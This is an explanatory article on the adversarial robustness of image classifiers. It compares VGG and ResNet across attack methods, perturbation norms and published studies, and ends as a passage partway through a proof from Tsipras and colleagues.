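# Network Architecture and Adversarial Robustness: VGG, ResNet and Why Clean Accuracy Is a Poor Guide

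## How resistance to adversarial perturbations is measured

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture, stored as a list of numbers for the colour values of each pixel, and returns a label such as "panda" or "school bus". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass those numbers through many layers of weighted sums, using weights learned from labelled pictures. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. The alteration can be too small for a person to see, but the size needed differs between network designs. A 2018 study of 18 networks found that older designs such as AlexNet and VGG took larger alterations to fool than the more accurate ResNets. Whether that finding holds depends a good deal on what one measures.

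The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network from the same year, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy then worked out whether raising or lowering each number in the image would increase the network's error, and changed every number by 0.007 in that direction, which is about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though a person sees the same panda. It labelled the added pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not simply a faint image of a gibbon.

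### AlexNet, VGG and ResNet

All three designs are convolutional networks. Their early layers slide small filters across the image and record where each filter's pattern occurs, and later layers combine those records into a score for each class. The designs became known for their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with about 1.3 million for training.

AlexNet came first, introduced in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012). It had 60 million parameters, in five convolutional layers followed by fully connected ones, where every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Its top guess was wrong on 39.7% of test images, a considerably lower error rate than any earlier model had achieved.

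VGG is named after Oxford's Visual Geometry Group, where Simonyan and Zisserman developed it. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) examined how much depth alone improves a network. They used 3×3 pixel filters nearly everywhere and built versions with 11 to 19 weight layers, of which VGG-16 and VGG-19 became standard. The layers form a plain stack, each feeding only the next. Simonyan and Zisserman also tried an older kind of normalisation in the 11-layer version, but it did not improve accuracy, and they left it out of the deeper networks.

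A few months later, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalisation in *Batch Normalization*. Their layer takes each unit's activations over a batch of training images, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies the result by one learned number and adds another. With it, they matched an existing classifier's accuracy in a fourteenth of the training steps. After training, the mean and standard deviation stay fixed, so the layer only multiplies each activation by a constant and adds a constant. An attack on the finished network therefore does not need to account for batches.

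ResNet uses batch normalisation after every convolution, but its defining feature is the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output. If the layers in a block compute F(x), the block outputs F(x) + x, so when the block has nothing useful to add, training can push F towards zero and the input passes through. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) proposed this design because a plain 34-layer network had a higher error than a plain 18-layer one (28.5% against 27.9%) and did worse even on the training images. With skip connections, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.0%. The plain networks also used batch normalisation, so the gain came from the skip connections. ResNets range from 18 to 152 layers.

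The original VGG has neither skip connections nor batch normalisation. Programmers later added batch normalisation, and both versions are called VGG. The difference matters because batch normalisation seems to affect robustness by itself. Comparing the original VGG with a ResNet changes skip connections and batch normalisation at once, along with depth and much else.

### The smallest change that works

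Comparing the robustness of networks requires a measure of how much an image has been changed. Let r be the list of differences between the altered image and the original. Its ℓ2 norm, written ‖r‖₂, is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Its ℓ∞ norm, ‖r‖∞, is the largest absolute difference.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can disagree about which of two perturbations is larger. A 224×224 colour image, the size VGG takes, contains 150,528 values, scaled here from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 1/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. Shifting a single value from 0 to 1 makes both norms 1. The first perturbation is therefore 255 times smaller than the second under ℓ∞, but larger under ℓ2. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, decline to say which norm is best, arguing that none matches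 human perception perfectly.

Once the norm is settled, the natural quantity is the minimal perturbation: the smallest change, in that norm, that makes the classifier get a given image wrong. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, write it for the ℓ2 norm as

Δ(x) = min ‖r‖₂ such that label(x + r) ≠ label(x).

Geometrically, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's label is the distance from the image to the nearest boundary between two labels. For a linear classifier, a short derivation gives a formula for this distance, but there is no such formula for deep networks.

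Take a classifier that computes the score f(x) = w·x + b and chooses one class if the score is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding r to the input changes the score by w·r, so an attack reaches the boundary when w·r = −f(x). Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one that moves the score most points straight along w, and it moves the score by ‖w‖₂ times its length (this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). The ℓ2 distance to the boundary is therefore

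|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂.

Now suppose the attacker may change every input by up to t, and no single input by more. The best plan is to move all of them by the full t, each in whichever direction hurts. That moves the score by t(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), or t‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights. The ℓ∞ distance is

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁.

Consider two such classifiers at the point x = (1, 1).

| Classifier | f(x) | ‖w‖₂ | ‖w‖₁ | ℓ2 distance | ℓ∞ distance |
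|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: w = (3, 4), b = 0 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| B: w = (5, 0), b = 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A is more robust under ℓ2 and B is more robust under ℓ∞. Both columns use the same point and exact distances, so the disagreement comes entirely from the norm. A depends on both inputs, and an ℓ∞ attacker can change both at once without making the perturbation any larger than if only one changed. B depends only on its first input, so the attacker gains nothing by also changing the second.

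The effect is modest with two inputs, but with n inputs ‖w‖₁ can be up to √n times as large as ‖w‖₂, a factor of 388 for a VGG-sized image. Goodfellow and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If the weights have average size m, changing every input by ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though each input still changes by only ε. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for this explanation to apply to them. Whether or not that explanation is right, the claim that VGG is more robust than ResNet is incomplete without the norm used to measure the perturbations.

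The formula also shows why a confident classifier is not necessarily robust. Multiplying w and b by ten makes every score ten times larger but does not change the distance to the boundary.

### DeepFool's average

The DeepFool algorithm applies the linear formula to nonlinear networks. It approximates the network as linear around the current image. For each other class, it divides the gap between that class's score and the original class's score by the ℓ2 norm of the difference between their gradients, which estimates the distance to that class's boundary. It then moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary and repeats the process until the label changes, usually within three rounds. A version for ℓ∞ divides by the ℓ1 norm instead, as in the derivation above.

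Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues summarize a network's robustness in one number by dividing the length of each perturbation by the length of its image, ‖r‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, and averaging the ratios over the test set. A perturbation of a given length therefore counts for less on a bright image than on a dark one.

On ImageNet, CaffeNet, a close relative of AlexNet, scored 0.0027 and GoogLeNet scored 0.0019. This means a change with 0.27% of the image's length was typically enough to fool CaffeNet, and 0.19% was typically enough for GoogLeNet. CaffeNet misclassified 42.6% of unaltered images and GoogLeNet 31.3%, so the less accurate network was harder to fool. The same was true of a pair of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, the more accurate network was harder to fool, with 1% error and a score of 0.20, compared with 1.7% error and a score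 of 0.11 for the other. Three pairs of networks are weak evidence for any rule about accuracy, and these early results already included an exception.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

All these figures are estimates, and any error overstates the network's robustness. A successful attack finds a change that fools the network. The minimal perturbation cannot be larger than that change, but it may well be smaller, because the attack may have missed a better route. DeepFool, for example, takes the step that looks best at each iteration, which does not guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation. A lower bound requires proof that no smaller change works. Carlini and Wagner describe this as much harder in practice, and every attempt they knew of in 2016 had needed approximations.

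A failed attack does not show that a network is robust. Carlini and Wagner attacked networks trained with defensive distillation, a method that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks succeeded on 100% of images, which showed that the method had not made the networks harder to fool.

A loose bound can distort comparisons because its looseness varies between networks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also estimated robustness with the one-step method behind the panda example, and got 0.035 for CaffeNet and 0.047 for GoogLeNet. Both figures are more than ten times DeepFool's, and they reverse its ranking, making GoogLeNet appear the more robust of the two. Part of the gap in size arises because they used a single step size for all images in the one-step method, the smallest that fooled 90% of them, so images that were easy to fool received larger perturbations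 than necessary.

### The attacks in common use

Nearly all the standard attacks are white-box. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the network, including its parameters. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss (the network's error on an image) with respect to every pixel value.

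The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the attack from the panda example. It computes the gradient once and sets

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient).

The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. As the derivation above shows, this is the best possible ℓ∞ attack on a linear classifier. If a network's loss curves between x and x′, however, the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the loss at x′. The method was designed for speed and does not search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

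Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. It recomputes the gradient after each step, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. For ℓ∞, that means clipping each value to within ε of the original. PGD is also used in adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes as an inner loop that runs PGD to find a damaging version of each training image and an outer loop that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that version.

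PGD can fail too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss function, cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by a large constant leaves every decision the same, but the confidence in the top class approaches 100%, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero for this reason in a published CIFAR-10 defence, and dividing the network's scores by a constant was enough for PGD to give a much more accurate assessment. This complicates comparisons between architectures, since two networks with identical decision boundaries could get different PGD results merely because one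 produces larger scores.

The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change directly. Its ℓ2 version minimises

‖r‖₂² + c · g(x + r),

where g is the amount by which the best competing score still exceeds the score of the class the attacker wants. Once the wanted class wins, g drops to zero and only the size of the change is left to reduce. A search over c finds the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds, since a large c makes the early steps greedy and the final change longer than it need be. The choice of g matters a good deal. Carlini and Wagner tried seven, and the best gave changes about a third as large as the worst, which was cross-entropy, the one earlier work had most often suggested.

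AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled to require no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. FAB searches for a minimal change that causes a misclassification. Square Attack uses only the network's outputs, so it still works where gradients have vanished. An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for nearly all of them, in 13 cases by more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test and do not claim that it finds the worst case.

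Any of these attacks can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The smallest change needed for an untargeted attack is therefore the one for the easiest target, and other targets can require much larger changes. Using the same attack on an MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.94 for the easiest target class, 3.47 for a random one and 6.03 for the hardest. Comparisons of distances from different papers therefore need to account for which kind of attack each paper used.

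### Robust accuracy and its curve

Minimal perturbations give one distance per image. The other common measure, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly when an attacker may make any change of size up to a budget ε. The usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 3.0 in ℓ2 for ImageNet.

The two measures carry the same information, provided one looks at every budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, define the curve

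ρ(ε) = share of test images whose minimal perturbation is larger than ε.

At ε = 0 the curve equals clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images the network gets right, because an image it already gets wrong needs no change. The curve can only fall as ε grows. Since attacks overestimate distances, a measured curve lies on or above the true one, and a stronger attack can only lower it. DeepFool's average instead measures the distance to a change in the network's label, whether or not that label was right, so an image the network already gets wrong still adds to the score.

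Testing at a single perturbation budget gives only one point on this curve, and the choice of budget can determine the result. If the budget is so large that an attack fools both networks on nearly every image, both score about zero and the test can't show which is more robust. If the budget is tiny, the scores measure little beyond clean accuracy.

Averaging the distances avoids picking a budget, but a single image that is very hard to attack can raise the mean enough to hide weakness on the others. Suppose network P has a minimal perturbation of 1 on each of four test images, while network Q has 0.2 on three of them and 4 on the fourth. Q appears more robust because its mean is 1.15 and P's is 1, but at a budget of 0.5, Q's robust accuracy is 25% and P's is 100%.

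P's curve stays at 100% until the budget reaches 1, then drops to zero. Q's drops to 25% at 0.2 and stays there until 4, so Q leads by 25% to zero at a budget of 2. The mean distance is exactly the area under the curve, and a long thin tail can contribute as much area as a short high block. DeepFool's average has the same distortion, and dividing by the length of the image does not remove it. Curves for real networks also cross. Scionis and colleagues found that the ranking of defended models changes with the budget. For an attacker limited to barely visible changes, the left end of the curve matters, and Q is much weaker than P there despite its higher mean distance.

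## VGG and ResNet compared as published

The claim that VGG is harder to fool than ResNet comes mainly from one comparison. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) attacked 18 networks with pretrained ImageNet weights. These were AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, three ResNets, five Inception networks (the family that began with GoogLeNet), three DenseNets (in which each layer takes input from all the earlier layers in its block), three MobileNets (small enough to run on phones) and NASNet (designed by automated search). Accuracy across the 18 ranges from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet to 82.7% for NASNet.

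### The 18-network study

Su and colleagues drew 1,000 random images from ImageNet's validation set and, for each network, excluded the images it misclassified. For their main results, they picked a wrong class at random and looked for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. In the ℓ∞ norm they used I-FGSM, a form of PGD that repeats the fast gradient sign step, and searched for the smallest perturbation budget at which it worked. In ℓ2 they used the Carlini–Wagner attack. Both attacks produced the target label on nearly every image, so an average over successful attacks alone would leave out few of the images that were hardest to attack.

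A third attack, EAD, adds the sum of the absolute pixel changes to the Carlini–Wagner objective, so it tends to change fewer pixels. It also succeeded almost every time. The study used it mainly to test whether adversarial examples made on one network also fool other networks, and those made on VGG did so unusually well.

Attack success rates were a poor measure of robustness. The Carlini–Wagner attack can be set to continue until the target class leads by a given margin. With a large margin, it almost never succeeded on MobileNet-0.50-160, although that was one of the easiest networks to fool. The range of output scores differs between networks, so the same margin is much harder to reach on some than on others.

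Attacks give only upper bounds on the minimal perturbation, so Su and colleagues also computed CLEVER scores, which estimate a lower bound. CLEVER samples points around an image, estimates how fast the network's outputs can change there, and uses that rate to estimate the bound. Because the score is a statistical estimate, it is not a guarantee for any particular image. CLEVER is slow to compute, so they used only 100 of the 1,000 images.

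Fooling AlexNet required the largest changes to the image. Networks of the same family were similarly robust even when they differed greatly in depth and size, and Su and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the number of parameters. VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, and MobileNet-0.50-160, with about 1.4 million, were both easier to fool than AlexNet, which has about 60 million.

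### A line through six networks

The best-known result of the study is a formula. Plotted against the logarithm of the error rate, the distances fell close to a straight line:

ℓ∞ distance = [2.9 ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] / 100.

Halving a network's error rate therefore lowers the expected distance by 0.02. Similar lines fit the Carlini–Wagner distances and the CLEVER scores. The values below come from putting each network's accuracy into the three fitted formulas, so they are not measurements.

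| Network | Accuracy | ℓ∞ distance (I-FGSM) | ℓ2 distance per pixel, × 10⁻⁶ (Carlini–Wagner) | CLEVER score, × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.9% | 0.038 | 11.7 | 8.6 |
| VGG-16 | 71.5% | 0.026 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| ResNet-v2-152 | 77.8% | 0.018 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| NASNet | 82.7% | 0.011 | 1.7 | 4.4 |

ResNet-v2 is a revised ResNet that puts the normalisation before each convolution. On these lines, VGG-16's distance is 1.4 times that of ResNet-v2-152 in ℓ∞ and 1.6 times in ℓ2, and its CLEVER score is 1.2 times as high. In an 8-bit image, the ℓ∞ distances are about 6.5 brightness steps for VGG-16 and 4.7 for ResNet-v2-152.

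The way Su and colleagues chose images could have produced this pattern by itself. AlexNet classifies about 57% of images correctly and NASNet about 83%, so AlexNet's average leaves out many difficult images that NASNet's includes. The images that remain for AlexNet are probably easy and far from any decision boundary. To check for this effect, Su and colleagues repeated the I-FGSM and Carlini–Wagner attacks on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly. The trend was the same, and on the new ℓ2 line VGG-16 still leads ResNet-v2-152 by a factor of about 1.6. This answers the objection fairly well, at least for easy images.

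The formula itself deserves less trust. Su and colleagues fitted it to only six networks: AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. They chose these six because no other network in the study beats any of them on both accuracy and distance. Among networks chosen this way, a more accurate one must have a smaller distance, or it would beat a less accurate one on both measures. The selection therefore guaranteed the downward slope, and only the nearly straight shape is a finding. The line also cannot extend much further, because it reaches zero distance at an accuracy of 88.2%, where every correctly classified image would have to sit exactly on a boundary.

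The networks off the frontier weaken the case that higher accuracy itself reduces robustness. MobileNet-0.50-160 is 59.1% accurate, close to AlexNet, and the formula would give it a distance of 0.036, but it was among the most vulnerable networks on every measure. Within the ResNet, DenseNet and Inception families, fooling the deeper networks took slightly larger ℓ∞ changes than fooling the shallower ones. Deeper ResNets are also more accurate (75.6% at 50 layers and 77.8% at 152), so accuracy and ℓ∞ robustness rose together in that family.

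### Three networks under four attacks

A year earlier, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) had published distances for VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, to test a new attack rather than to rank the networks. Their Boundary Attack needs only the label a network returns. It starts from random noise that the network assigns to a wrong class, then takes small random steps towards the original image, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. Brendel and colleagues compared it with three gradient-based attacks on 250 ImageNet images, counting any wrong label as a success.

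The published figure is the median squared ℓ2 length of the change, divided by the number of values in the image. Squaring exaggerates the gaps between networks, so the table gives square roots, which are proportional to the ℓ2 distance for images of a fixed size.

| Attack | VGG-19 (× 10⁻⁴) | ResNet-50 (× 10⁻⁴) | Inception-v3 (× 10⁻⁴) | VGG-19 divided by ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 1.0 |
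| DeepFool | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.5 | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| Boundary Attack | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Under three of the four attacks, VGG-19 is more robust than ResNet-50 by about the same factor that Su and colleagues found with targeted ℓ2 attacks. FGSM shows no lead, but it is by far the weakest attack here. The smallest figure in each column is the best estimate of robustness, and it is always DeepFool's. FGSM's figure is 2.3 times DeepFool's on VGG-19 and 3.7 times on ResNet-50, so FGSM overstates ResNet-50's robustness more, by just enough to hide the difference.

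VGG-19's lead was largest under the Boundary Attack, which never computes a gradient. This suggests that VGG didn't look robust only because its gradients misled the other attacks.

*An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues, 2023) used DeepFool on the two older designs, AlexNet and VGG-19, with 16,500 ImageNet images. The average change, relative to the length of the image, was on the order of 10⁻³ for both networks. Changes to individual images varied by several orders of magnitude, down to 10⁻⁸ for AlexNet and 10⁻⁷ for VGG-19. These figures are too coarse to confirm or rule out the factor of about 1.5 between the two networks on the fitted ℓ∞ line.

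### Segmentation networks point the other way

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as "car", to every pixel of an image. Segmentation networks usually add layers to an image classifier, called the backbone. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) attacked two designs, FCN8s and Deeplab v2, each with a VGG-16 backbone and with a ResNet-101 backbone. They concluded that the ResNet version of each design was more robust.

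The two FCN8s networks make an unusually good comparison because they perform almost equally well on unaltered images. The table gives their intersection over union on Pascal VOC, a set of labelled photographs, under two versions of the I-FGSM attack. This score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area the two cover. One version of the attack is designed to cause any error, and the other to produce the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Attack budgets are ℓ∞ limits in 8-bit brightness steps.

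| Budget | Any error: VGG-16 | Any error: ResNet-101 | Least likely class: VGG-16 | Least likely class: ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.7 | 68.8 | 68.7 | 68.8 |
| 0.25 | 55.7 | 55.9 | 61.5 | 58.7 |
| 1 | 39.9 | 42.0 | 52.5 | 47.8 |
| 2 | 25.8 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 37.6 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 14.2 | 10.4 | 18.2 |

Under the untargeted attack, ResNet-101 does better than VGG-16 at every budget. Under the targeted attack, VGG-16 does better at budgets of 0.25 and 1 but much worse at 8.

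Arnab and colleagues used short attacks. Their rule for the number of steps gives one at a budget of 0.25, two at 1, three at 2 and ten at 8. ResNet's lead also depends on how strong the attack is. At a budget of 8, single-step FGSM leaves the VGG version with a score of 19.9 and the ResNet version with 32.0, a gap of 12 points, but ten steps reduce the gap to about 4. A longer attack might have reduced it further, since the one-step attack also did relatively worse on the ResNet in the figures from Brendel and colleagues.

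Weak attacks probably don't account for the whole disagreement. The Deeplab pair shows a similar lead for ResNet (13.1 against 7.6 after ten steps at a budget of 8), although the ResNet version is also better on unaltered images, at 73.3 against 66.9. The tasks also differ. A classifier either gives the right label or doesn't, so each image has one minimal perturbation. A segmentation score declines gradually as more pixels go wrong, and an attack can raise the total loss on pixels that are already wrong without lowering the score. VGG's lead in classification may not carry over to segmentation. Arnab and colleagues left open how skip connections affect robustness.

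### Comparisons since 2023

Later studies that include VGG have not always settled how its robustness compares with that of other networks. The most carefully designed is *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which covers 55 ImageNet networks, including three VGGs and ResNets of 50, 101 and 152 layers. It compares curves of robust accuracy across a range of attack budgets instead of accuracy at a single budget. The researchers chose this method because two earlier studies had disagreed about transformers, a newer kind of network. One had found them more robust than convolutional networks and the other had found no difference, because the two studies had tested at different budgets.

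Liu and colleagues also scored the networks on ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and bad weather, using a scale where AlexNet gets 0 and higher is better. VGG-19 scored 11.1, ResNet-50 23.3 and ResNet-152 30.7. AlexNet therefore came last and the deepest ResNet first, which is the reverse of the adversarial ranking that Su and colleagues reported. Any resistance VGG has to deliberate attacks is therefore no reason to expect it to handle ordinary corruptions better.

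In *A Comparative Study of Adversarial Robustness in CNN and CNN-ANFIS Architectures*, Shankar, Dogga and Cohen (2026) trained their own networks on four sets of small images. They mainly wanted to know whether a classifier based on fuzzy logic could replace a network's last layers, but they also report results for a plain VGG-like network and a plain ResNet-18. On MNIST, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the VGG-like network kept 98.2% accuracy under PGD and ResNet-18 kept 84.1%. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, ResNet-18 kept 26.6% and the VGG-like network 20.0%, even though the VGG-like network was more accurate on unaltered images (85.6% against 82.5%). ResNet-18 also led on CIFAR-100, by 7.9% to 5.3%.

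These accuracies under attack are suspiciously high for networks with standard training, and PGD seems to have been badly tuned. Each step moved a pixel value by only 1/35 of the budget, and Shankar and colleagues do not give the number of steps. Ten steps could have moved a value by at most 29% of the budget from where it started. Square Attack, which uses random search and no gradients, reduced both networks' accuracy more than PGD did at every budget on MNIST, and at the smallest budget on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. PGD has full access to the network, so it should do at least as well as random search. The 14-point lead on MNIST may therefore be due as much to the attack's failure as to differences between the networks.

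Switching to a stronger attack can also make networks hard to compare, because nearly all of them may score poorly. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of image classifiers, AutoAttack brought nearly all networks without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, so the study used FGSM and PGD instead. These weaker attacks spread the scores out, but this may be because they fail more often on one design than on another. A strong attack with a much smaller perturbation budget avoids both problems, as does a search for the minimal perturbation.

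In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned VGG-16, VGG-19 and three ResNets with the same settings on four datasets. For each network, they looked for the perturbation budget that cut its accuracy to a third. Those budgets would have ranked the designs directly, but the study was about the shape of the perturbations and reports how concentrated and smooth they were, so its results don't show which design is more robust.

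### What else differs between published networks

For standard ImageNet classifiers, the better attacks all need somewhat larger changes to an image to fool the published VGG weights than the published ResNet weights. This result is useful for choosing between those particular weights, but it does not show that the VGG design causes the difference, because the networks differ in several other ways.

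Each design appears with a single set of weights. Retraining a design from a different random start gives a different network, and none of the ImageNet comparisons shows how much its distances would vary. Even accuracy varies with the weights used. VGG-16 is slightly more accurate than VGG-19 in the study by Su and colleagues (71.5% against 71.1%) but slightly less accurate in the one by Liu and colleagues (71.4% against 72.2%). The two VGGs resemble each other more than they resemble any ResNet, which is somewhat reassuring. But networks of one family often come from the same research group and share its training methods, which could also make them alike.

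Training methods changed a good deal between 2012 and 2017, with newer networks using different schedules, penalties on large weights and ways of varying the training images. These choices can affect robustness directly. Liu and colleagues point out, for instance, that a suitable penalty on large weights can increase the distance between an image and the decision boundary. If VGG's training did this better than ResNet's, anyone comparing the finished networks would wrongly attribute the difference to architecture.

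The 18 networks do not all take images of the same size, so Su and colleagues divided each ℓ2 distance by the number of pixels, which overcorrects. If every one of n values changes by δ, the ℓ2 length is δ√n, and dividing by n leaves δ/√n, which is smaller for larger images. If two networks needed the same change at every pixel, one with 299×299 inputs, as in Inception-v3, would score 25% lower than one with 224×224 inputs, as in VGG, solely because of its input size. Dividing by √n instead would reduce a 1.6-fold lead for the network with smaller inputs to 1.2-fold. The ℓ∞ distances need no such correction, although a larger image still gives an attacker more values to change.

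The main results also depend on targeted attacks. Su and colleagues had a good reason to include them, because a very accurate network has learned to tell similar dog breeds apart, and an attacker who accepts any error could succeed with a small perturbation that swaps one breed for another. They checked that the least likely class was nearly always unrelated to the true one, and the trend held for that target too. But the ratio between targeted and untargeted distances could differ between designs, and Brendel and colleagues provide untargeted results for only three networks.

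Batch normalisation, which ResNets use and the original VGG lacks, is the hardest of these differences to discount. Of the six networks behind the fitted line, the three most robust (AlexNet and the two VGGs) lack it, while the three most accurate (ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet) use it. The line would therefore look much the same whether higher accuracy or batch normalisation reduced robustness. Separating the two effects requires training the same network with and without batch normalisation.

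## Theories of how accuracy and robustness come apart

The distance from an input to a linear classifier's decision boundary has an exact formula, which also gives a rough estimate for a deep network. The estimate shows how two equally accurate networks can differ greatly in robustness. The main theories differ on whether high accuracy itself reduces robustness, partly because they make different assumptions about the data.

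### Margin and gradient

Let m(x), the margin, be the score a network gives the correct class minus the score of a rival class. Near x, the gradient ∇m(x) sets how fast the margin can fall, so to a first approximation

distance to the boundary ≈ m(x) / ‖∇m(x)‖.

The norm in the denominator is the same as in the linear case, and with many classes the estimated distance is the smallest ratio among the rival classes. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses this estimate in training, penalising every training image whose estimated distance is below a chosen target.

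Clean accuracy depends only on whether the correct class has a positive margin over every other class. Suppose two networks classify the same images correctly, each with a margin of 2, but one has a gradient norm of 100 and the other 400. Dividing the margin by the gradient norm gives estimated distances to the decision boundary of 0.02 and 0.005. The networks have the same clean accuracy, but by this estimate, changing the first network's prediction takes a perturbation four times as large.

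Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how much of a network's vulnerability its gradients explain. They trained many copies of one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with different defences, then attacked them with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5% of the pixel range. Regardless of the defence, the average size of the loss gradient almost completely determined how often the attack changed the label. Accuracy and robustness can also move in opposite directions within a single architecture. When the researchers kept training a network after its loss had reached its minimum, test accuracy rose slightly, but the gradients grew considerably and robustness fell sharply.

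The estimate fails where the gradient changes between the image and the boundary. Suppose the margin starts at 1 and initially falls by 1 per unit of distance t, which puts the estimated boundary at t = 1. If the margin is really 1 − t − t², it reaches zero at t = 0.62, so the estimate is too large. If it is 1 − t + t²/2, it never falls below 0.5, so there is no boundary in that direction. In networks like VGG and ResNet, most of the change in gradient happens at kinks, because their units output zero for any negative input and each score is made of linear pieces. The estimate is exact if the nearest boundary lies in the same piece as the image.

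Errors in first-order estimates of the distance to the decision boundary may not average out. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites evidence that the boundaries tend to curve one way more than the other, and *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) notes cases where the first-order estimate was poor. DeepFool's repeated steps reduce the problem. If one architecture's boundaries curve more than another's, gradients at the image could make that architecture look more or less robust than it is.

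### A task where accuracy costs robustness

Unlike the theories discussed so far, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which high accuracy provably harms robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small, so each one alone is almost useless for predicting the label.

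With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time. The average of the 10,000 weak features has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can shift the mean of this average to −0.03y, which makes its sign wrong more than 99% of the time. The same attacker cannot flip the sign of the first feature, because that would require moving it from 1 to below 0.

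Mixing the two kinds of feature does not get around the problem. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

against an ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so a classifier that is 96% accurate can keep at most 76% under attack, one that is 99% accurate at most 19%, and one that is 99.9% accurate at most 1.9%.

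The proof is short. Call an input consistent if its first feature and its weak features point to the same label, and conflicting if they disagree. On clean data the weak features always come from the true class, so a share p of inputs are consistent and 1 − p are conflicting. Let a be the fraction of consistent inputs on which the classifier goes against the weak features, and b the same fraction for conflicting inputs. On clean data, going against the weak features is always an error, so

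pa + (1 − p)b ≤ δ.

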